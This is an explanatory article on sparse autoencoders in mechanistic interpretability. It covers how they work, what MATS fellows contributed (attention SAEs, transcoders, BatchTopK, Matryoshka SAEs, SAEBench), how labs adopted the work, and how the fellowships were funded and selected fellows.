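# From sparse autoencoder fellowships to jobs: where the researchers went and what they brought with them

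## Sparse autoencoders and research fellowships

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can read. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. In 2023 and 2024, many of the people working on SAEs were on short funded fellowships in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The largest of these fellowships is MATS, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Some of its fellows later joined Google DeepMind, Anthropic, start-ups, government institutes and universities.

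### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list it produces at one point while processing one input is called an activation. In many layers, each number in the list is the output of one neuron, so an obvious way to interpret the model is to look for the inputs that make each neuron's output large.

Researchers tried for years to understand networks one neuron at a time, but kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) connect this approach to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system, and note that biologists have found polysemantic cells in brains too. Attention heads, which are larger components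 that move information between positions in the text, also mix several jobs.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often think of it as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that needs thousands of features has to let their directions overlap, and each neuron then takes part in many features. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers faintly along neighbouring directions, so superposition is useful only if most features are inactive most of the time.

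Older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis cannot undo superposition, because they never return more directions than the activation has dimensions. Interpretability researchers therefore turned to sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s that looks for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any given data point. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is true of real networks or just a useful way to think about them.

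### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, whose entries are the latents. The decoder turns the latents back into an approximation x' of the original activation. In the standard form:

```
encoder:  f  = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
decoder:  x' = W_d f + b_d
loss:     L  = ||x - x'||² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_n)
```

Each row of the encoder matrix W_e measures how strongly the activation points in one direction. The encoder bias b_e shifts that value up or down, and a negative bias acts as a threshold that weak values don't pass. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each latent is either zero or positive. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The decoder bias b_d adds a constant offset, so the latents don't have to encode it.

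Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the loss small over millions of activations. The squared error term is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The other term is the total activity of the latents multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses, and it drives most latents to zero on any given input. If λ is zero, the SAE can reconstruct activations well while using many latents at once, but those latents need not match anything in particular. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when every latent is off. Even a moderate λ makes active latents slightly too small. If one latent of true size 1 has to reconstruct the activation alone, the loss is lowest when the latent is 1 − λ/2. Some later designs were made to remove this shrinkage.

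Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simpler variant with no decoder bias and a single matrix for both encoding and decoding. They reasoned that the direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the one that defines it, and sharing the matrix also halved the memory needed. They also fixed the length of each direction. Otherwise, an SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making its latents tiny and its directions long.

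A toy example shows both why the method works and where it fails. Each activation in a network has only two numbers, so it is a point in a plane. The network stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder uses these three directions as both encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero.

Suppose only the second feature is active, with size 1, so the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving latents of (0, 1, 0), and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

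When the first and second features are both active, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The first latent gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, for a total of 0.5, and so does the second. The third latent's total is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The latents are then (0.5, 0.5, 0), which picks out the right two features but at half their true size. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so none of them can be recovered.

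More training would not help. For the first latent to read 1 both when its feature is alone and when either of the others joins it, its encoder row would have to give zero for both the second and third directions, and in a plane only a row of zeros does that. The scheme still works because features are rarely active at the same time. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a single active feature is 99 times as common as a pair, but if each is active half the time, pairs are as common as singles. Real activations also have far more than two dimensions. Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, has 512 at the point they examined. That leaves room for many directions nearly at right angles to each other, so any one overlap causes a much smaller error.

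The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers who hope that each latent matches one feature have to check after training. Cunningham and colleagues did this partly with an automated procedure. They prompted a language model to describe the texts on which a latent is active, then used a second prompt to have it predict from that description how active the latent would be on new text. They scored the latent by how closely the predictions matched its actual activity. They also inspected latents by hand and found, for instance, one that was active almost only on apostrophes, whereas the nearest single dimension of the raw activation mixed apostrophes with other information.

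A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it imitates what a layer computes instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect one property the researcher chose beforehand, such as whether a statement is true. An SAE needs no labels, and its appeal was that it might find features nobody had thought to look for.

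The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. SAEs also take a lot of compute on big models, because an SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it is trained on. They take much less on a model the size of Pythia-70M, so someone with a few months and modest compute could use the method.

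### What a fellowship provides

An AI safety research fellowship generally offers an experienced mentor, a stipend, some money for computing and about three months to work on one project. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows now do 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing support, most meals and $2,000 a week for computing. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which more than 80% of fellows get. The length of the initial program varies, and MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 round for ten weeks.

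The terms were tighter when most of the SAE work began. The research phase lasted about eight weeks in summer 2023 and ten weeks in the two rounds of 2024. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for summer 2024, a fellow received $12,000 for completing the programme, which works out to $30 an hour at the expected 40 hours a week. A charity called AI Safety Support, rather than MATS, paid this. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a MATS research manager tracked their progress and helped with obstacles. Fellows had to submit a written research plan halfway through and give a short talk at the end.

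The weekly stipend has hardly changed since then, but the extension has. In 2024 the extension lasted two to four months, and fellows had to win outside grants to cover their living costs, desk space and usually their computing. Many finished their papers during the extension, so a good part of the published work depended on a second round of fundraising by the fellows.

Interpretability was the most popular subject, featuring in 52% of the closing talks in winter 2023–24, so MATS planned to reduce its share in the next round. The programme has grown considerably since then. MATS had supported 213 fellows between its start in late 2021 and May 2024, and the total was 631 by September 2026. It planned its summer 2026 round for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

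Other programmes worked similarly. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into small teams under a mentor. One of its teams wrote *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper about a fault in SAEs. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches people with mentors for part-time projects they can do remotely.

### Who paid for it

Most of the traceable money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advises the foundation Good Ventures and other donors on grants. For the summer 2023 round, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* records another $428,942 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helped run the programme. Open Philanthropy added $732,631 for winter 2023–24. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November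 2023)* lists two further grants totalling $2,641,368, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists two totalling $3,382,029 for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds. Together these grants come to about $8.4 million.

On its fundraising page at Manifund, a platform for charitable donations, MATS gave the cost of one fellow as about $35,000, excluding staff time. At that rate, the 60 fellows of summer 2023 would have cost about $2.1 million, and Open Philanthropy's grants for the round would have covered about four-fifths of that. Smaller donors, giving through Manifund, paid for 8.5 extra places the following winter. MATS also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and DALHAP Investments.

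Open Philanthropy classified the 2024 grants as "capacity building", its term for bringing more people and organisations into a field. MATS likewise described its mission as finding and training talented people. Neither had promised a particular scientific result, so the funder would get close to what it was paying for even if the fellowships mainly trained future employees.

### Research programme or hiring route

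These fellowships may have mainly advanced SAE research, with jobs as a by-product, or mainly supplied staff who took the method they had learned into industry. MATS claims credit for both research and careers. It counts more than 220 papers and lists SAEs among the research agendas its fellows helped to develop, and it reports that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Both accounts could be partly right, and three tests help show how far each is true.

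One question is whether other researchers adopted the fellows' results, by running their code, training SAEs to their designs or changing plans because of their findings. Citations are weak evidence of this, since a paper can collect them by being early. Credit is also hard to divide. MATS's page for the paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists only one of the five authors, Hoagy Cunningham, as its fellow. Direct testimony is better evidence, but it is scarce and often vague. Tristan Hume, a donor to MATS, wrote on Manifund that Marius Hobbhahn's interpretability research as a fellow had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. He did not say which research, or what the team did differently.

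Another test is how many fellows were hired, and by whom. The number hired should be measured as a share of everyone who worked on SAEs during a fellowship, including those who found no job in the field. The testimonials on MATS's website don't include this share. Even a high share would not show how much the fellowship contributed, because some fellows were strong enough candidates to have found such jobs without it.

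The last test is whether the people hired brought the method with them or found it already there. Dates help answer this, since a former fellow who arrived after a team had started publishing on SAEs joined an existing effort. But a method can also reach a company without anyone changing jobs. Three of the seven interpretability mentors MATS announced for summer 2024 already worked at Google DeepMind, and they could immediately share whatever their fellows learned about SAEs with colleagues there.

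## What fellows added to sparse autoencoder research

Fellows took over the SAE method from Conjecture, an AI safety company, while a larger team at Anthropic was also developing it. The fellows did not invent the SAE and were not the first to try one on a language model. Most of what they added came later, when they applied SAEs to more parts of a model, changed how researchers train them and found several faults in the method.

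### The first papers

In September 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a simple version of dictionary learning that December, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they made artificial activations from directions they had picked. There were twice as many directions as dimensions, and only a few were active at a time. They trained an SAE on this data and compared each true direction with the closest direction the SAE had learned.

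On artificial data, the SAE recovered the directions of the true features almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find some other set of directions that rebuilt the data just as well. The sparsity penalty had to be in the right range, but that range covered almost a factor of ten, and the SAE still worked with eight times as many latents as true features. The results on real activations, from a six-layer language model that the team had trained on Wikipedia, looked so different that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's features. They published anyway so that others could continue the work.

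Anthropic was already training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Trenton Bricken, who had commented on the Conjecture report, repeated its artificial-data experiment there. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who also publishes as Logan Riggs, wrote their own and released it with *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes what the pair did next. Smith trained SAEs on a six-layer language model and found, for instance, a latent that detects dollar signs in typeset equations. Cunningham then had language models describe and score the latents, which were much easier to interpret than neurons. With three co-authors, they turned this work into the September 2023 paper. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's first full paper on SAEs, came out on 4 October.

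Cunningham and colleagues studied two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the smaller model, they compared SAE latents with single dimensions of the activation, random directions, principal components and independent components, which are directions chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. They scored 150 features from each method with their automated procedure, in which a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. SAE latents had the highest average in the early layers, but they were about level with independent components in layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in the final layer. Their scores were also modest. The first five latents in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, with an average of 0.31.

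A second experiment tested whether the latents affect the model's output. In the test sentences, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with a different name, such as Vanessa, and saved the latents at one layer. They then ran the original sentence and copied in some of the saved latents, to see how few were needed to produce the output for the other name. At layer 11, a small number of SAE latents got closer to that output than the same number of principal components. But only the principal components reproduce it exactly when all of them are copied, because the SAE loses some information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, rose from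 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a smaller model than Cunningham's team, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, compared with at most 50 million in the earlier work. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and used separate matrices for the encoder and decoder. They also regularly restarted latents that had stopped responding. Cunningham's team had run into this problem on neuron layers, where so many latents went dead that sometimes fewer remained than there were neurons. Anthropic then trained a second model from a different random start and matched each latent to the most similar one from that model. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the latents reflect more than the randomness of one training run.

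Huben's team and Anthropic came to SAEs independently of each other. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben (2023) wrote that both had followed the Conjecture report, though he did not know how directly it had influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still treating them as one of several approaches. Anthropic would therefore have come to SAEs without any fellow's work.

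People disagreed about how valuable the earlier paper was. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted SAE work by both independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances of 2023. They also cite an unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety, who objected that only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Several later fellows copied Anthropic's training set-up rather than Cunningham's, which partly supports the objection. But Anthropic had tested only a one-layer model, while Cunningham's team had shown that the method gave readable latents in models with many layers.

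### How the five authors came together

The September 2023 paper had five authors, but only Cunningham was a MATS fellow at the time. He listed both MATS and EleutherAI as his affiliations and wrote that MATS had helped him greatly. EleutherAI, an open research group whose members collaborate largely on the chat platform Discord, provided computing donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported Cunningham's work on the paper.

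Smith lived on a stipend from that fund, which paid him $40,000 every six months for two years. Zhang and colleagues describe the grant as funding for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, so it did not specifically call for an interpretability paper. Aidan Ewart was an undergraduate at the University of Bristol. According to his CV, he joined MATS in January 2024, after the paper, and worked there on making models robust to attack. Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy and listed no institution. Sharkey had moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation.

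Cunningham, Ewart and Smith did most of the work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, their summary for the forum LessWrong, they estimated that it took three main researchers about four months. Cunningham handled the automated scoring, Ewart the experiment with names, and Smith the close study of single latents. MATS supported one of the three, who also had other funding. The paper came out of a loose network of grants and volunteers that MATS had joined, so it is weak evidence that such work needed a fellowship.

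### Attention outputs

The fellows' contribution is clearer in later work. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which holds the neurons. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. Cunningham's team had mainly studied the residual stream and Anthropic the MLP. Smith had trained an SAE on attention outputs, but Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski were the first to examine these outputs thoroughly, partly with MATS support. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentored many MATS fellows, suggested the project.

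Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mostly on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. They joined the outputs of a layer's heads into one list of numbers and trained a single SAE on it, closely following Anthropic's set-up. Each head fills its own section of the list, so you can split a latent's decoder direction into 12 pieces, one per head. The length of a piece, divided by the sum of all 12 lengths, measures how much of the latent comes from that head. If three pieces had lengths of 6, 3 and 1 and the rest were zero, those three heads would account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the latent.

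In most layers, about 15 to 20 latents were active at a time. When the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model, it kept 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions. They sampled 30 latents per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable. On Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, the figures were worse: 90 active latents, 75% of the benefit and 66% interpretable.

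Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs to attention mainly to show that the latents could help answer open questions about a model. Krzyzanowski inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of the model's 144 attention heads and found only 14 heads whose latents were all closely related. This suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two unrelated tasks. The estimate is rough because one person interpreted only ten latents per head, but the team confirmed, without using SAEs, that one of the heads performs two separate tasks.

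Another question was why models have several induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head helps the model predict "B". GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 that seemed to do the same thing, but the latents suggested that one of them mainly works when at least two tokens (words or parts of words) in a row match the earlier text. To check, the team took real examples of long matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. That head's average attention to the relevant place dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43.

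They also returned to the task with Alice and Bob. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Small uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what the signal was. Three latents suggested that it was whether the name had come before or after the word "and". When the team changed the names and added filler text but kept that relation, the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" cut this to 43%. These results are better evidence for SAEs than interpretability scores, because the latents led to specific predictions that the team could test by other means. However, the results come from a few case studies in a small model.

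### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model but not how the model computes one feature from another. The MLP between two points is non-linear, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on the rest of the input. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, a researcher still doesn't know whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames would do the same.

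Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which imitates it using only a few active latents. The influence of latent i on latent j in a later transcoder, at the same position in the text, is then a simple product:

```
influence of i on j = z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)
```

Here z_i(x) is how active latent i is on the input x, d_i is the direction it adds to the output, and e_j is the direction latent j responds to. Only z_i(x) depends on the text. The other factor is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights without running the model. If it is close to zero, latent i has almost no direct effect on latent j for any input. Influence that passes through an attention head needs a further term for where the head attends, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

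The fellows tried to work out what latents do without seeing any text that activates them. In one blind study, they traced a latent in GPT-2 Small back to earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic references. When they looked at the text that activates it, they found semicolons in lists of references. Blind studies reduce the risk that researchers see what they expect to see, which is a serious problem when they judge latents by eye.

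Transcoders were also about as easy to interpret as SAEs. The team mixed 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, too small a gap to mean much. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders only, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Later, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than SAE latents. It also proposed a version of the transcoder with a skip connection, a linear path that runs alongside the sparse latents.

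Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea of a transcoder to two earlier proposals that nobody had explored in detail, one of them by Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic. They also thank Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, for the conversation that led them to try it. Their own contributions were the method for tracing circuits and the first thorough evidence that transcoders work.

### Changes to training

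Much of the research in 2024, by both fellows and lab staff, was about how the sparsity penalty shrinks active latents. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Gated SAEs in April 2024. One part of a Gated SAE's encoder decides which latents are on, and another estimates their size. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer shrinks the estimates. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard ones to reconstruct activations equally well.

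Three months later the same group published a simpler design, JumpReLU. Each latent has a threshold learned in training. Values below it become zero, and values above it are unchanged. The penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their total size, so a large value is penalized no more than a small one. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each number, but thresholds of this kind give no useful gradient, so the group had to approximate one.

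OpenAI removed the penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), first released in June 2024. Its autoencoders keep the k largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. Because the researcher chooses k, there is no need to search for a penalty that gives the right sparsity. The paper adapted this TopK rule from older work on k-sparse autoencoders and showed that it works with up to 16 million latents for GPT-4, a far larger scale than any fellow had the compute for.

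Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, fellows under Nanda, changed how TopK limits the number of latents in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). TopK allows every input the same number of latents, even though some inputs contain more features than others. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs together. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, one with latent values of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 0.1 from the second, so it drops the 3 but keeps the 0.1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both inputs, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

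After training, the SAE has to handle inputs one at a time, so the fellows replaced the batch limit with a fixed threshold estimated from the training data. The result is in effect a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, but easier to train. BatchTopK, a small but useful refinement of a lab's design, reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and about as well as JumpReLU.

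End-to-end SAEs changed the goal of training. A standard SAE is trained to reproduce the activation, including any parts that later layers don't use. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Jordan Taylor and two colleagues put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model during training and penalised changes in the model's final predictions. For the same effect on predictions, their SAEs needed fewer latents in total and fewer active at a time, and the latents were no harder to interpret. Taylor was a MATS fellow, but the other three worked at Apollo Research.

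Cunningham's team had already tried something similar, reporting in a note to their 2023 summary that training on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions gave better results than before. An SAE trained on predictions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by only 2.6. The later paper developed this preliminary finding into a proper method. Its drawback is that each training step takes more compute, because it has to run the rest of the language model as well as the SAE.

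### Faults in the latents

In September 2024, *A is for Absorption*, by David Chanin and colleagues at LASR Labs, described a fault in SAEs that better reconstruction could not fix. The team looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. They found latents that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on certain words starting with S. On those words, a more specific latent activated instead, such as one for the word "short". They called this feature absorption and found it throughout the hundreds of SAEs they tested.

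The sparsity penalty causes the "starts with S" latent to miss the word "short". Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is p + c. An SAE with one latent for each direction has to switch both on, for a total activity of 2. If the second latent's direction is instead p + c, scaled to length 1, that latent alone can rebuild the activation exactly with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%. The "starts with S" latent can stay off for "short" and still detect other S words if its encoder row is p − c, which gives 1 for p but 0 for p + c.

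Training therefore rewards an SAE for leaving gaps in its general latents. Limiting the number of active latents has the same effect, because absorption frees a place for another one. Someone using a latent to detect deception, for example, could see it work on many examples and never learn about the cases it misses. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate the problem.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, to counter it. The method trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. The first might consist of latents 1 to 2,000 and the next of latents 1 to 6,000. Each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". When the word is "short", the squared error is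 2 if the general latent is off and 1 if it is on. Training therefore pushes the general latent to respond to every word that starts with S, and the larger dictionaries can add more specific latents.

On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than earlier designs, and researchers could use them to remove one concept from a model with less damage to other concepts. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. MATS lists two of the four authors, Bussmann and Adam Karvonen, as its fellows. Noa Nabeshima had developed the idea independently, and the nesting came from earlier work on representations of images and text. Even so, this was the most original of the fellows' SAE designs, because it changed what the SAE was meant to learn, not just how accurately it reconstructed activations.

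In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether a good enough SAE would give a complete list of a model's basic features, as many researchers had hoped. To test for completeness, the team added latents from a large SAE to a smaller one. Some only duplicated existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. To test whether latents are basic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents split into simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

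There may be no single correct size for an SAE, because a small one misses features and a large one combines them into more specific ones. The authors, including Sharkey, who had started this line of research, recommended choosing a size to suit the task. That is a much more modest aim than the complete list of features Cunningham and colleagues had hoped for in 2023.

### Tools and benchmarks

Some of the fellows' most widely used work was software. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in winter 2023–24, trained SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small and released them so that others could study latents without training their own SAEs. His training code, at first called mats_sae_training, became SAELens, a standard library for training and loading SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues thanked him for helping adapt it for transcoders, and later fellows added new designs to it. Johnny Lin, an independent developer,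 created Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent and the text that activates it. Kissane and colleagues used it to interpret latents quickly.

By late 2024 there was no good way to choose between the many SAE designs. Developers mostly reported sparsity and reconstruction error, which are easy to measure but don't show whether the latents are useful. With more than ten collaborators, Karvonen helped lead *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests. The tests cover absorption, automated interpretability and the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model, among other things. Another test starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue. A language model picks out latents that look irrelevant to the classifier's task. If removing them makes the classifier more accurate, the SAE has separated the cue from the real evidence. An earlier version of this test needed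 a person to pick the latents, which made it too slow for comparing many SAEs.

The team released more than 200 SAEs along with the tests. Better scores on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction, did not reliably go with better scores on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with the size of the SAE. This cast doubt on much of the progress that fellows and labs had claimed in 2024 on the basis of better reconstruction. Several team members had also worked on Matryoshka SAEs, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test of them, but anyone can rerun it.

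### What the labs took up

Google DeepMind adopted the work on attention first. Kissane and colleagues report that Rajamanoharan's group built on an early draft of their paper to train SAEs on the attention outputs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024, also joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer, as the fellows had done, but its SAEs use the company's own JumpReLU design.

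Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models. It said the technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the first collection. This is good evidence of influence, because the company changed its own existing design. But Nanda had supervised the Matryoshka work and co-written the Gated and JumpReLU papers, so no one had to persuade a team unconnected to the research. The collection also includes transcoders, some with the skip connection that Paulo and colleagues had proposed.

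Anthropic made more ambitious use of transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With these they built a replacement model whose steps a person can follow, and drew graphs of how latents lead to a particular answer. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original about half the time. The paper cites Dunefsky and colleagues and uses the same product of decoder and encoder directions to calculate connections between latents. The original suggestion had come from Anthropic, so the fellows had in effect run a pilot study of an idea the company had not yet pursued far.

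I have found no similar evidence that a frontier lab used BatchTopK or end-to-end training in a major release, though researchers now often compare other methods with both.

Their effect on practice was smaller than that of the attention and transcoder work, probably because lab staff were working on the same problems. Fellows had more influence where they took on questions that lab staff had left open: what attention heads do, whether transcoders work, and why a latent that looks right can miss obvious cases.

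Small refinements have also become much easier to produce. A MATS fellow in a later round asked Claude to improve an SAE's performance on a benchmark with artificial data and left it running overnight. By morning, Claude had raised the SAE's score for detecting the true features from 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

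## How a fellowship project became a qualification for a job

A mentor chose each fellow from a large pool of applicants and watched them work for months on a paper about sparse autoencoders. Employers have come to value the mentor's opinion of the fellow at least as much as the paper.

### From applicant to candidate

Neel Nanda mentors a group of fellows, called a stream, at MATS. For the round that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He looked for a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and did not require experience. Five of his eight fellows in the previous round had done very little interpretability before.

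Nanda had room for about 32 applicants in a paid, five-week online phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks with reading, talks and projects lasting a few days, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. He would choose about eight people, based mainly on the sprint, for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper. Many fellows then stay for the extension to finish the paper or write another.

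Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over 12 weeks. Two people working 40 hours a week put in 960 hours over the same period. He uses the meetings mostly for decisions that beginners find hard, such as which problem to choose, when to give up on it and which experiment would settle a question. The fellows write the code and run the experiments.

The stream already worked much like this when many of the SAE projects began. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that Nanda accepted 30 people for the online phase and took ten into the research phase. The online phase included teaching on SAEs and a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published less than seven weeks before the phase began. Pairs who reached the research phase continued their sprint projects, so they arrived in Berkeley with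 an idea they had already tried out. Twenty-four trainees received $4,800 each, and another 15 took part unpaid because MATS was short of funds.

In summer 2023, most fellows faced only one round of selection. MATS had 461 applicants and accepted 69 for a month of training, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. Sixty went on to the research phase, because two of the 15 mentors made a further cut. Nanda has also selected fellows differently from other mentors. He relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews, he wrote in a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round.

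Some other mentors used a standard programming test. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on it, compared with 15% of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of data from five rounds, found that the test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. This is partly because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, most of whom had similar scores. But even the whole application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. An employer with only a CV and a test score probably can't predict much better, so a mentor who has watched a candidate do research knows things that are hard to find out any other way.

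Mentors thought getting a job took more than the ability to write a good paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, they judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI lab.

When the programme ended, three-quarters of the summer 2023 fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career, as did more than 60% of the winter group. The extension gave them time to improve that record. MATS found that 75% of the 36 fellows in the 2024 extension published their results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

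### Why SAEs suited short projects

Two people could do SAE research in a few months because models were open, code was shared and the work needed only modest computing power. They could tell within hours whether a change had helped by checking the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, so they could make progress between meetings with their mentor.

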